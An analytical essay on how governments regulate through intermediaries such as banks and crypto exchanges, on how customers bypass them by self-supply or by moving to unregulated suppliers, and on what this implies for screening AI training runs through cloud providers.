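# Regulation through intermediaries after activity moves in-house: lessons for screening AI training through cloud providers

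## How governments regulate through intermediaries

Governments can control an activity by placing a legal duty on whoever carries it out (a direct duty) or on a firm that the activity passes through (an intermediary). Banks are a familiar example of an intermediary. Many countries now place similar duties on cryptocurrency exchanges, and some proposals would extend them to cloud providers, which rent out computing power.

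Governments regulate through intermediaries mostly for practical reasons. Millions of people could try to launder money in the United States, but only a few thousand banks could take their deposits. Banks are easy to find, can lose their licences and already have staff who keep accounts. Regulating people directly often works poorly when they are numerous and hard to find. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) gives the example of the No Electronic Theft Act, which let US prosecutors charge people who shared copyrighted works online even if they made no profit. Without more money or priority for enforcement, the Act did not reduce copying to its level before computer networks.

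The duties differ from law to law, but nearly all of them come down to four jobs:

1. identify the customer, including the people behind it if it is a company;
2. keep records of what the customer does;
3. report some of this to the government;
4. refuse service, by turning a customer away or cutting one off.

Customer screening ("know your customer", or KYC) means checking who a customer is, who owns it and what it is doing. Of the four jobs, only refusal stops an activity by itself. Identification, records and reports give officials information that somebody still has to act on.

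### One bank account, from opening to closure

Suppose a furniture importer with three owners, who hold 50%, 30% and 20%, opens an account at a US bank. The bank must follow the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US statute on anti-money-laundering (AML) duties. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, administers the Act.

The bank must identify everyone who owns at least 25% of the company, directly or indirectly, and one person with significant responsibility for running it. It therefore identifies two of the importer's owners and a manager, but not the owner with 20% unless that person is also the manager. For each person, the bank collects a name, a date of birth, an address and an identification number, according to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026). It then verifies their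 identities. The bank may take the customer's word that these people own the company unless it has facts that cast doubt on it, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN’s Proposed CDD Rule* (2026). The bank keeps the file, and officials see it only if they later ask for it.

Once an account is open, the bank has to monitor it. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the manual that US bank examiners share, describes the routine. The bank keeps a record of every transfer of $3,000 or more, and of cashier's cheques and similar instruments that it sells for between $3,000 and $10,000. It reports cash transactions above $10,000. Larger banks also run software that raises an alert when account activity breaks a preset rule or differs from the customer's past behaviour or that of similar customers.

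These rules can miss a lot if the bank sets them badly. A filter that flags only cash deposits of more than $10,000 in a day will miss a customer who deposits slightly less. If the importer deposits $9,500 on each of four days, the bank takes in $38,000 in cash and files no cash report. A better filter adds up smaller deposits over a couple of weeks.

The government routinely receives the cash reports and very little else. A grand jury can also subpoena account records, the FBI can demand them with a National Security Letter, and investigators can use a 314(a) request, through which FinCEN has banks search their files for named suspects. But each of these starts from a suspicion officials already have.

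A suspicious activity report, or SAR, by contrast, requires the bank to judge whether activity is suspicious. Suppose a bank employee follows up an alert and finds no ordinary reason for the importer's deposits. The bank must file a SAR on transactions that total $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they involve illegal activity, that the customer designed them to evade the Act, or that they have no apparent lawful purpose. Four deposits just under the reporting threshold would probably qualify as evasion. The bank has 30 days to file after first detecting the facts, and another 30 if it has not yet identified a suspect, according to *Suspicious Activity Reports (SAR)*, a page from the OCC, which regulates national banks. Federal law protects the bank from civil suits over the report.

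The state learns most from these reports, which give it a name, a set of transactions and a reason for suspicion, possibly about somebody no investigator had heard of. Their usefulness depends on the bank, and the FFIEC concedes that no bank can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction that flows through it.

A bank that files a suspicious activity report (SAR) does not have to close the account, but FFIEC has examiners check that the bank has a procedure for considering closure when suspicious activity continues. The bank also does not need to review the customer separately afterwards. FinCEN suggested in 2000 that banks file again at least every 90 days on continuing activity. Many people took this to mean that banks must conduct separate reviews, but guidance from NCUA (2025), the credit union regulator, corrects that reading.

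Suppose the bank closes the account anyway. It may tell the importer that the closure relates to suspicious activity, but it may not reveal that a SAR exists. Five federal agencies confirmed this in a joint statement of September 2026, which National Law Review's *Federal Agencies Clarify What Banks May Tell Customers and Other Third Parties* (2026) summarises. The state learns almost nothing from the closure itself, and this bank can no longer monitor the importer. The whole sequence starts again with a new file if the importer goes to another bank, but not if it stops using banks.

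Some of these rules may not last, because the United States, which has one of the most developed systems of this kind, currently seems to want less paperwork from it. Hill (2026) reported in *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds For Banks* that the Treasury Secretary told a House panel in September that the administration was moving towards looser transaction reporting. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed that if a bank has properly established an AML programme, bank regulators should take certain actions against it only over the most serious deficiencies in how it runs that programme. In November, the government dropped a plan to lower the $3,000 record-keeping threshold to $250 for some cross-border transfers, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026).

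### Kraakman's conditions

The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) is an influential account of when it is sensible to give a private firm such duties. It defines gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers, so refusal is central to the theory. Kraakman also allowed for other roles, and a bank plays each of them to some extent. Zittrain summarises them as the "whistleblower", who alerts the authorities; the "bouncer", who turns people away on simple grounds; and the "chaperone", who uses a long relationship with a client to monitor and influence what the client does.

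Kraakman set four conditions. Two of them concern whether anyone needs a gatekeeper at all. The misconduct has to be serious and of a kind that practicable penalties cannot deter, and the gatekeeper must lack sufficient reasons of its own to prevent it. Money laundering seems to qualify on both counts. Launderers hide behind companies and false names, and a bank can earn fees on their deposits as it does on anyone's. (Stolen cards are different: a bank that has to refund the victim will look for them without any order from the state.)

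Another condition is that legal rules must be able to induce the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost. Kraakman also counted the harm to innocent third parties, such as a lawful importer that loses an account because its payments looked odd.

The remaining condition matters most for what follows. Gatekeepers must be able and willing to prevent misconduct reliably, "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers". This means that wrongdoers must not be able to avoid the gatekeeper by going to someone else.

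Even when customers stay, intermediaries may be unwilling to police them. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, points out that law firms, investment banks and accountants depend financially on the clients they are supposed to monitor, and may work harder at escaping liability than at preventing wrongdoing. Badly designed liability rules can also reward intermediaries for not knowing what their customers do. Zittrain recounts two defamation cases against early online services. CompuServe won in 1991 because the court believed, wrongly, that it could not screen what users uploaded. Prodigy, which did screen messages, was held to the heavier responsibility of a publisher in 1995, and the court acknowledged that Prodigy might choose to be more passive in future.

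The Bank Secrecy Act deals with part of this problem by protecting banks that report. The scholars Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels proposed a similar arrangement for corporate gatekeepers, who would receive immunity in return for reporting any suspicion to a regulator. Tuch supports the idea but shows how hard it is to get the immunity right. If the immunity is narrow, an underwriter (the investment bank that helps a company sell its shares to the public) still has to investigate as thoroughly as before, and its own report may count as a red flag that obliges it to investigate further. Broad immunity would let the underwriter report its suspicion early and then stop looking. A duty to report is easier to enforce than a duty to prevent wrongdoing, but it can lead gatekeepers to do less to prevent it.

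Market alternatives are a worse problem, because gatekeepers cannot fix them by being more diligent. Even a perfectly run bank cannot stop a launderer who does not bank there. Where the alternative is another bank, lawmakers can put the same duties on every bank, so a customer who leaves one will face the same questions at the next. Concentration makes this easier, since a customer turned away by three or four dominant firms may find no one else to serve it. But where the alternative lies outside the set of firms with duties, all four jobs fail, even if the rule satisfies everything else on Kraakman's list.

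The failure is a matter of degree, though, because the alternative may be slow, expensive or risky, and a rule that pushes wrongdoers towards it still hinders them. It is doubtful whether even banks would satisfy a strict reading of "reliably". Tuch's comparison may be a better test. Gatekeeper liability is justified only if, combined with liability for the wrongdoers themselves, it deters wrongdoing more cost-effectively than other arrangements would. He thinks this is difficult, perhaps impossible, to demonstrate to policymakers who are wary of new liability. It becomes harder when customers leave, because those who stay keep paying for the screening while it catches less.

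### Two forms of bypass

Bypass means carrying on the activity without the regulated intermediary, whether to save money or to avoid the rule. It takes two forms:

- Self-supply: a person keeps cryptocurrency in a self-custody wallet, whose keys nobody else holds, and needs no exchange to store it.
- A supplier outside the rule, often a new kind of business: a person invests through a US investment adviser who does not yet have to file SARs.

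The adviser example exists because the US perimeter is a list. The AML programme rules that FinCEN enumerates apply to banks, casinos, money services businesses, broker-dealers, mutual funds, insurance companies, dealers in precious metals and jewels, credit card system operators and a few other types of firm. A business of a type that is not on the list has no such programme duty, however much its work resembles a bank's. FinCEN did write a rule in 2024 to add certain investment advisers. Bolter (2026), in *FinCEN Finalizes 2028 Compliance Date For Adviser AML Programs*, reports that it has since moved the compliance date from January 2026 to January 2028. So this form of bypass has a known remedy, which is to extend the list, and the remedy can take years. (It is also often partial. The client's money will usually pass through a bank somewhere, though that bank may see only the adviser's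 fund and not the person behind it.)

This remedy doesn't work for self-supply, because no firm is left to add. In file sharing, for example, music and film companies won their case against Grokster, a maker of file-sharing software, in the US Supreme Court in 2005, but Zittrain judged that the victory had no practical effect on the distribution and use of such software. Newer peer-to-peer networks often had no central website or service that a court could shut down. He expected regulators to turn next to the people who write software, whom he called a "less palatable" set of intermediaries, and to demand programs that someone could alter or recall after users had installed them.

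Either form of bypass lowers coverage, the share of the regulated activity that still passes through an intermediary that screens it. Coverage measures activity rather than the number of customers, so losing one large customer can reduce it sharply. For example, if a service has 100 customers and the one that accounts for 90% of all use leaves, the intermediary still screens the other 99, but coverage falls to 10%.

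### Training runs, chips and cloud providers

A company makes an AI model in a training run, a long computation that repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output fits the training data. Frontier developers, the companies that make the most capable models, use many thousands of specialised chips in parallel for this, often for weeks or months. Analysts commonly measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, based on Nvidia's H100 chip, so a chip with twice the capacity of an H100 counts as two. US export controls use total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,832. A developer can rent chips from a cloud provider (the largest are called hyperscalers), which owns and runs the machines. The developer sends its program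 and data over a network and pays for what it uses. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) treats these providers as intermediaries that could verify identities, keep records and classify what customers run. A developer can also buy the chips and train in-house, in a data centre it owns or controls, but then no outside provider is in a position to do these jobs.

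## Why customers leave an intermediary, and which leave first

Most companies that stop using an intermediary are not trying to escape a rule. The furniture importer from the bank example can pay a haulier for each delivery or buy a lorry and hire a driver. Economists call this a make-or-buy choice. Ronald Coase's *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the classic account, argues that buying a service costs more than its price because the buyer also has to find a supplier, negotiate and write a contract. Doing the work in-house avoids those costs but adds others, since managers use resources less well as they take on more. A firm therefore keeps bringing work in-house until the next task would cost as much to organise internally as to buy.

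Oliver Williamson, in *Transaction-Cost Economics* (1979), explained which tasks these tend to be. Suppose the importer needs lorries fitted out for one kind of sofa. A haulier that buys such a lorry has little other use for it, and the importer has few other hauliers to turn to, so each can press the other for better terms when the contract comes up for renewal. An importer that ships twice a year will probably accept this, but one that ships every day can keep its own lorry busy and has a good reason to buy one. Large, regular users with specialised needs are therefore the most likely to leave, whether or not anyone regulates the haulier.

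### A simple model of leaving

Now suppose the government makes hauliers check who their customers are and what is in the crates. The model below is only an illustration with invented numbers.

Self-supply costs a fixed amount F (the lorry) plus c for each unit of use (fuel and the driver's time). The intermediary charges p per unit, and the rule adds a compliance burden k per unit. The burden includes any fee the haulier passes on, but also paperwork, delay and the loss of privacy. A customer that uses V units pays F + cV on its own and (p + k)V through the intermediary, so it saves money by leaving when

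V > F / (p + k − c).

This assumes that p + k is greater than c. If each unit costs more in-house than from the haulier, nobody saves money by leaving, however much they use.

With F = 300, p = 1.00 and c = 0.70, the thresholds are:

| Customer | Burden k | Leaves above |
|---|---|---|
| Any customer, no rule | 0 | 1,000 units |
| Ordinary customer under the rule | 0.05 | 857 units |
| Customer with something to hide | 0.30 | 500 units |

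An inspection is a small nuisance to a furniture importer but a serious problem for a smuggler. Some customers may even prefer a haulier that checks its loads. So among customers of the same size, those the rule is meant to catch have the most reason to leave.

By contrast, a small smuggler who uses 10 units pays 13 through the haulier, including the burden, and would pay 307, or 30.70 per unit, to do the same work alone. If the haulier catches him and refuses to serve him, he may well give up. An intermediary rule works best when the user is small and the equipment is expensive.

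### Coverage after the large customers leave

Suppose the haulier has 100 customers. Ninety-five use 10 units each and five use 900 each. Before the rule, each large customer pays the haulier 900 and would pay 930 to haul its own goods, so it stays. The rule raises its bill to 945, and it leaves to save 15.

The five customers that left the haulier use 4,500 units, while the 95 it still screens use only 950 between them. Coverage has therefore fallen from 100% to about 17% of units, but a regulator that counted customers would put it at 95% and think the rule was working well.

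This result depends on how much the large customers use. If they used 800 units each, they would stay with the intermediary under the rule, and coverage would remain at 100%. If they used 1,100, they would have bought their own lorries before anyone proposed a rule. Coverage would then be about as low as in the first example, but repealing the rule would not bring them back. An official who sees only that large customers have gone cannot tell whether they left because of the rule.

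The fixed cost matters even more. With F = 3 in place of 300, the threshold under the rule drops to about 9 units, so all 100 customers leave and coverage is zero. Self-custody of cryptocurrency is close to this case, because wallet software is usually free. Where F is very high, only the largest users can leave, but they may account for most of the activity. (How much AI computing this describes is a matter of measurement.)

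### Goodhart's boundary problem

The British economist Charles Goodhart called the same effect in finance the boundary problem. In *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008), he argued that regulation that actually constrains firms puts them at a disadvantage to those just outside the regulatory perimeter, so business moves outside it.

He developed the argument with four other economists in *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* (2009). Customers move because they can get better terms outside the regulated sector. Regulated firms follow them, often by setting up their own businesses there. Before 2007, for example, banks sponsored "conduits" and structured investment vehicles, companies that held loans and securities off the banks' own books. Many supervisors seem to have been surprised by how much the banks relied on them. The five economists argue that supervisors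 should have expected it, and that if regulated firms are not looking for ways around a rule, the rule may simply be ineffective.

Size thresholds also create a boundary, and activity clusters just below it. The economists did not mind this for hedge funds because they wanted funds to stay small enough to fail safely. Such clustering is less welcome in screening, as with the importer's $9,500 deposits.

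A government could put pressure on unregulated lenders by telling banks to cut off the payment services and emergency credit that these lenders often need, but according to *The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, this probably would not work for long. A foreign bank could provide the services instead, or hedge funds could set up their own central institution. In the haulage model, three customers that use 300 units each are far too small to leave on their own, but if they share a lorry, they use 900 units between them and can leave together.

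Governments can also extend a rule to activity outside it. In Britain in the early 1970s, "fringe banks" outside the main controls did much of the lending on property. They collapsed with the property market in 1973, the Bank of England organised a rescue of the better ones, and the Banking Act of 1979 extended regulation to all banks. In the model, putting the same burden on users who supply themselves returns the threshold for leaving to 1,000 units. The rule then gives no one a reason to leave, although customers above 1,000 units will still leave for ordinary commercial reasons.

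How much it matters when customers leave a regulated intermediary depends on the rule's purpose. British bank regulators were relieved when foreign banks financed Canary Wharf, a huge office development in London, because they wanted to keep British banks safe and did not need to stop the project. Regulators who use banks to find money launderers have no such reason for relief when the launderers go elsewhere.

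### Rules or commerce? The evidence from US mortgages

American home lending is probably the best-measured case of customers crossing a regulatory boundary. Non-banks, which economists often call shadow banks, take no deposits and so avoid most bank regulation. They made 20% of US mortgages in 1990 and more than 65% in 2020, according to the Kansas City Fed's *Interest Rates and Nonbank Market Share in the U.S. Mortgage Market*. This is bypass through a supplier outside the rule, since few households can finance a house themselves.

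*Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, working paper 2017, published 2018) is the standard study of the causes. It uses federal records of individual mortgage applications and loans, mostly from 2007 to 2015, when the non-bank share nearly doubled.

Bank regulation tightened everywhere after the financial crisis, so a national trend cannot separate its effect from that of better technology. The study therefore compares counties that depended on banks needing to build up a lot of capital with counties that did not. *Regulating Banks in the Era of Fintech Shadow Banks* (Seru 2019), a lecture by one of the study's four economists, lists the other pressures they examined: new capital rules on the right to collect mortgage payments, lawsuits over past lending, and changes in which agency supervised a lender. Banks retreated further where these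 pressures were stronger, and non-banks gained most in the same places.

To isolate the effect of technology, the study compares non-banks that lend almost entirely online with other non-banks. Both kinds are outside bank regulation, so rules should not explain the difference between them. Online lenders charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more, which suggests that borrowers were paying for convenience.

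Buchak and colleagues then used a model of the mortgage market to estimate from these comparisons how much of non-bank growth each cause explains. The published version attributes about 60% to regulation and about 30% to technology, but the split was about 55% and 35% in the first draft and 70% and 30% in a later one. The comparisons between counties support the claim that regulation moved a good deal of lending, but they are not enough to estimate its share to within ten percentage points.

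Studies of other kinds of lending give some support. Seru describes a study by Irani and colleagues, which found that the non-bank share of large corporate loans made jointly by several lenders rose from about 20% in 1992 to 70% in 2014. Non-banks stepped in particularly where banks had to hold more capital against the loans. He also cites a study by Tang of an accounting change that led some banks to tighten personal lending from 2011. In the affected counties, the number of applications to an online lender rose by 25% and their value by 39%. I found no comparable measurement for rules that only require customers to identify themselves.

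Later work on mortgages also found that regulation mattered, but in a more complicated way. *Mortgage Securitization and Shadow Bank Lending* (Gete and Reher, 2020) studied the Liquidity Coverage Ratio, a rule that makes large banks hold assets they can sell quickly. The rule favoured securities made from mortgages that the Federal Housing Administration insures, which raised the securities' prices. Non-banks make many of these loans and sell them on, so the higher prices made their funding cheaper. Gete and Reher attribute 22% of the growth in the non-bank share between 2013 and 2015 to this effect. In terms of the haulage model, the rule made the alternative cheaper, in addition to any effect it had on the cost of staying.

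There is less evidence that technology drew customers to non-banks. *Investing in the Shadows* (Li and Zhou, 2026) uses job advertisements to measure lenders' spending on technical staff, and finds that banks were more likely to invest than non-banks. Three large online lenders grew from 2% of the market in 2010 to 13% in 2021, but that accounts for only about 31% of the non-banks' gain. Li and Zhou attribute most of the expansion to strong demand for mortgages and tighter bank regulation. Their model predicts that the non-bank share will fall if interest rates stay high and bank rules loosen. If it does, at least some of these customers left banks because of the rules and will return when the rules are relaxed.

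The strongest challenge comes from a later paper by the same economists. *The Secular Decline of Traditional Banking* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2024) found that the share of all lending to American households and firms financed on banks' own books fell from 55% in the 1970s to 33% in 2023. Most of the decline came from borrowers' growing use of debt that investors can trade, and regulation played a "secondary role". This does not contradict the mortgage result, because the later paper covers fifty years and measures who holds loans, while the earlier one measured who made them. But it is a good reason not to apply the 60% figure to other markets.

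Some customers could not leave. In another paper, once titled *The Limits of Shadow Banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues found that non-banks replaced banks in mortgages that are easy to sell on, but much less in mortgages that the lender has to keep and fund itself. A non-bank without deposits has no cheap way to fund the loans it keeps.

The mortgage studies are also limited as evidence about screening. The rules in these studies mostly raised banks' costs, and borrowers left to get cheaper or easier loans, not to avoid detection. FinCEN extended its anti-money-laundering rules to non-bank mortgage lenders in 2012, so a borrower who left a bank could escape the effects of its capital rules and still face a lender required to report suspicious activity.

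### What screening catches when customers stay

Even full coverage does not mean that a screen catches much. Its yield is roughly

coverage × detection × action,

where detection is the share of wrongdoing passing through the intermediary that it notices, and action is the share of those cases in which somebody stops or punishes it. If a haulier notices half of all smuggling and officials act on half of its reports, the screen catches 25% at full coverage. At 17% coverage it catches about 4%. It catches nothing if the five large customers that left were the only smugglers, which is why coverage of the wrongdoing matters more than coverage of the activity as a whole.

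Banks are a useful baseline because most large sums have to pass through one eventually. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large US banks, surveyed 19 of its members for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). Those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed some 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) that European authorities investigated about 10% of such reports further.

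Both figures measure action, and the American one probably understates it, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without telling the bank, so a useful report may never produce an inquiry. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed staff at six law enforcement agencies for *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020). About 72% said they had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. The survey shows that the reports are useful to investigators, but it does not measure what share of laundering they help to stop.

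Detection is harder to measure, because nobody has a list of the launderers that banks missed. Researchers usually skip to the end and compare the money that governments recover with an estimate of all criminal proceeds. The results are dismal:

- Europol's *Does Crime Still Pay?* (2016) estimated that EU authorities confiscated 1.1% of criminal profits between 2010 and 2014.
- The UN Office on Drugs and Crime, in *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows* (2011), put global seizures at less than 1% of laundered proceeds, and probably around 0.2%.
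- Ronald Pol, in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), estimated that the policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and costs over a hundred times what governments recover.

Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday dispute the basis for all such ratios in *Can the AML System Be Evaluated Without Better Data?* (2018). They argue that no credible estimates exist of how much money criminals launder, globally or in any country, so nobody can judge the policy by whether that total falls. Recovered money is also a poor measure, because it understates the effect of screening by leaving out crimes that people abandoned when they could not bank the proceeds, and overstates it by including money that police found without a bank's help. The evidence indicates that governments recover very little criminal money even where banks screen nearly everyone,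 but nobody has shown how much more crime there would be without the screening.

The costs are in dispute too. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software, estimated in a 2023 survey that financial crime compliance costs $206 billion a year worldwide. GAO looked at the accounts of 11 US banks and found that Bank Secrecy Act compliance took between 0.4% and 2.4% of their operating expenses in 2018. Eleven banks cannot represent the whole industry, but the share was about 2% at each of the three smallest and less than 1% at each of the three largest, which suggests that much of the cost is fixed.

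When compliance costs are fixed, each departure raises the burden per unit on the remaining customers, which encourages more of them to leave. In the haulage example, a burden of 0.05 per unit on 5,450 units totals 272.50. If the haulier must still spend that full amount after the five large customers leave, the burden on the remaining 950 units rises to about 0.29 per unit. The threshold for leaving then falls from 857 units to about 511, so a new customer that uses 600 units, and would have stayed under the original threshold, now has a reason to buy its own lorry.

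## Self-custodied cryptocurrency and the limits of what exchanges can see

A cryptocurrency holder can leave an exchange within minutes by installing free software and moving the coins, whereas the furniture importer has to buy a lorry before it can stop using its haulier. "Exchange" here means any regulated firm that holds or moves cryptocurrency for customers (the usual legal term is virtual asset service provider, or VASP). Exchanges in most large markets now have much the same duties as banks, but their customers can leave far more easily.

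### Keys, wallets and the public ledger

Bitcoin and similar currencies exist as entries on a blockchain, a public ledger with identical copies on many computers. Each entry assigns an amount to an address, a string of letters and numbers. Spending the money at an address requires the matching private key, a secret code. A program called a wallet uses the key to sign an instruction to move an amount to another address. The computers on the network check the signature without seeing the key, then add the transfer to the ledger. They do not check who signed, so anyone who copies the key can spend the money. An owner who loses the key usually cannot get the money back.

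When a customer keeps cryptocurrency at an exchange, the exchange holds the key, so it can identify the customer and record or refuse each payment. FinCEN's *Requirements for Certain Transactions Involving Convertible Virtual Currency or Digital Assets* (2020) explains that in a self-custody wallet, only the user holds the key, which may be stored in a program or written on paper. Regulators call such a wallet unhosted. According to Schulte Roth & Zabel's *FinCEN Releases Notice of Proposed Rulemaking and FAQs*, the US Treasury compared it to an anonymous bank account because only a code identifies its holder. The comparison is slightly misleading, because anyone can read the cryptocurrency's ledger, whereas a bank keeps its customers' statements private.

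For every transfer, the ledger records the sending and receiving addresses, the amount and the time. It does not record names, locations, the reason for the payment or whether one person controls both addresses. Anyone can create as many addresses as they like. North Korean hackers who stole nearly $1.46 billion in February 2025 moved the money through more than 125,000 Ethereum wallets, according to the *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets the global standards against money laundering.

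Some payments never reach the ledger, because when two customers of the same exchange pay each other, the exchange usually just changes its own books. Investigators therefore need exchange records as well as the ledger, which contains most movements of money but no names. Exchange records identify customers but don't show where money goes after it leaves the exchange.

### Three transfers under the Travel Rule

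The Travel Rule is supposed to attach names to transfers. In 2019, FATF adopted detailed requirements that apply its existing standard for the information that must accompany bank payments to cryptocurrency. An exchange has to obtain information about the payer and the payee, keep it, and send it immediately and securely to the firm at the other end. FATF cannot legislate, so each country has to write the rule into its own law.

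Suppose Ana wants to pay Marek 5,000 euros in a stablecoin, a token pegged to a currency. If both use exchanges, Ana's exchange already knows who she is, and she gives it Marek's name and the address where he receives payments. Her exchange sends both names and the account details to Marek's exchange, which can check his name against its customer file and query the payment if the name doesn't match. Each exchange now has a record that names both people, and each has checked the identity of its own customer. The government has received nothing at this point, but police can request the record from either exchange, and exchanges must report suspicious payments, as banks do.

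If Marek has a self-custody wallet, Ana's exchange has nobody to send the information to. FATF advises exchanges to collect it anyway. The exchange then holds Ana's verified name, Marek's wallet address and whatever name Ana gave for him. If she gives a false name, no second firm will notice the mismatch.

The exchange can at least look up the address on the ledger. FATF describes a French exchange that noticed a customer making small, frequent transfers of stablecoins to one outside wallet for no apparent commercial or personal reason. Analysis software showed that the wallet was directly linked to addresses sanctioned for terrorist financing. The exchange reported the customer to France's financial intelligence unit, with identification and transaction details. In another case, a payment firm in Singapore found that two wallets it held had received $5.9 million and $250,000 from an outside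 wallet. The outside wallet had received $200,000 from another wallet linked to terrorist financing. In both cases, the firm could name a customer and follow the money at least one step beyond its own accounts.

In the third kind of transfer, Ana has already moved her tokens to a self-custody wallet and pays Marek's wallet directly. No exchange takes part, so the Travel Rule does not apply. The public ledger shows 5,000 euros' worth of tokens moving between two addresses, but nobody has recorded a name or has a duty to report the payment if it looks suspicious. No exchange can refuse the payment either, though the company that issued the stablecoin can often freeze tokens at a particular address. The most useful record may be the one Ana's exchange kept of her earlier withdrawal, if it knew that the wallet was hers.

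This gap exists because FATF's standards generally place duties on intermediaries rather than individuals, except in the case of sanctions. A company that only makes wallet hardware or software does not count as a VASP. Similarly, under FinCEN's guidance in the US, someone who buys goods from their own wallet on their own behalf is not a money transmitter.

### What FATF found about transfers between wallets

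FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (3 March 2026) calls transfers between self-custody wallets a "key vulnerability" in the stablecoin system, mainly because they involve no intermediary. Criminals can also place several wallets between themselves and the nearest exchange. An exchange may monitor the wallet its customer pays, but it has a limited view of what happens four or five transfers later.

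To write the report, FATF twice asked members of its project team and its contact group on virtual assets for information. They supplied 29 case studies of threats, criminal methods and government measures, and 25 submissions about legal duties, regulatory problems and good practice. FATF also surveyed private firms, including stablecoin issuers and blockchain analytics companies, and discussed the results with them at a virtual meeting. The report covers developments up to the end of 2025.

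This is a reasonable way to learn which methods criminals use, but it cannot show how common they are, because governments can only submit cases they know about. At least three of the four criminal cases that FATF describes in most detail came to light because an exchange noticed something odd. In India, for example, an exchange spotted customers who deposited stablecoins, sold them at once and withdrew rupees, all from internet addresses in Southeast Asia. It eventually reached 21 of them, and the case led officials to scam compounds in Cambodia and Myanmar where trafficked Indians were working. A scheme that never touched an exchange would be much less likely to appear in the case studies, so they probably overstate how often exchanges can help.

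One of two things FATF wants governments to watch is whether people begin to spend stablecoins widely on goods and services without first converting them into ordinary money. Most criminals now need to cash out eventually, and investigators try to follow the money to an exchange that can identify them. If sellers accept stablecoins and spend them with others who accept them, the money may never reach such an exchange.

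Some sanctioned buyers and sellers already trade in cryptocurrency without cashing out. FATF cites assessments that North Korean entities have used the stablecoin USDT to trade in military equipment and in raw materials such as copper for munitions. Iran has begun to accept virtual assets as payment for weapons. These cases show that large purchases without cashing out are possible, but they are weak evidence about ordinary commerce. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, doubts that people use stablecoins for payments as much as is sometimes claimed, and thinks that most demand for stablecoins comes from trading in other cryptocurrencies.

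It is also unclear whether governments and firms can get accurate data on how much money moves between wallets. FATF tried to measure this in 2021 but could not give definitive figures because the numbers from different analytics companies were too far apart. Labelling is probably part of the difficulty. Analysts have to decide whether each address belongs to an exchange or a private user, and an exchange's address that nobody has identified yet looks like a private one. A transfer between one person's two wallets may also look like a payment between two people.

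Few governments are trying to fill the gap. In the survey for FATF (2026), the body's annual update on how countries apply its standards, only 31 of 133 jurisdictions said they collected and assessed figures on these transfers. Yet 58 of the 66 that gave a risk rating rated the transfers as high risk, so at least 27 did so without reporting that they collect and assess such figures. They may well be right, but it is hard to see how they would know if the problem grew or shrank.

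Chainalysis, which sells blockchain analysis to governments and exchanges, estimated that illicit crypto transactions totaled $154 billion in 2025 and that 84% of this was in stablecoins. These figures depend on which addresses Chainalysis has linked to crime. They also do not separate out transfers between self-custody wallets, since criminals can move stablecoins through exchanges as well. FATF says that a "significant proportion" of illicit stablecoin transactions go through self-custody wallets, but gives no number.

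Estimates of illicit cryptocurrency activity in 2019 depend heavily on the measure used. Chainalysis put it at about $10 billion, or roughly 1% of all cryptocurrency activity. In the same year, FinCEN received suspicious activity reports covering about $119 billion, which it said would equal 11.9% of the market. The larger figure is not a good estimate of crime in 2019 either, because most of it related to earlier years and suspicious activity often turns out to be lawful.

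### Travel Rule laws and their enforcement

The Travel Rule has made more progress on paper. Press accounts of FATF's July 2026 update tend to quote one figure, that 83% of jurisdictions have passed Travel Rule legislation, up from 73% in 2025. The figure is correct, but its denominator is only 109 jurisdictions. FATF's network has 205 members, of which 147 answered the survey. Some of those did not get the Travel Rule questions, for example because they had not decided whether to allow exchanges. (A footnote gives 129 respondents for these questions, and the update does not explain why the percentage uses 109.)

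A smaller denominator also accounts for about half of the ten-point increase. The number of jurisdictions with a law rose from 85 to 91, while the number included in the calculation fell from 117 to 109. If the denominator had stayed at 117, the share would have risen only to 78%.

The table gives several ways of measuring progress, with some percentages calculated from FATF's counts.

| Measure | Jurisdictions | Share |
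|---|---|---|
| Have passed a Travel Rule law, among those in FATF's calculation | 91 of 109 | 83% |
| Have passed a law, among the whole network | 91 of 205 | 44% |
| Have taken supervisory or enforcement action on it, among those with a law | 36 of 91 | 40% |
| Have taken such action, among the whole network | 36 of 205 | 18% |
| Meet or mostly meet FATF's standard on preventive measures, among those assessed | 43 of 149 | 29% |

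The whole-network shares slightly understate progress, because 21 of the responding jurisdictions ban exchanges outright and have less need of the rule. FATF assumes that the 58 jurisdictions that did not respond have made no progress.

The enforcement figures are more worrying. Of the 91 jurisdictions with a law, 55 had issued no findings or directives about the Travel Rule and had taken no other action over it. That is 60%, although the update's summary describes it as "almost half". FATF offers the fairly innocent explanation that many of the laws are new, and that supervisors may still be setting up their systems or helping exchanges to comply. It also suggests that the rule may be hard to supervise.

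All the survey answers are self-reported, and FATF did not check them. The last row of the table comes from formal assessments of each country, which are a better guide to quality. But they cover other preventive measures as well as the Travel Rule, and some are several years old and predate recent laws.

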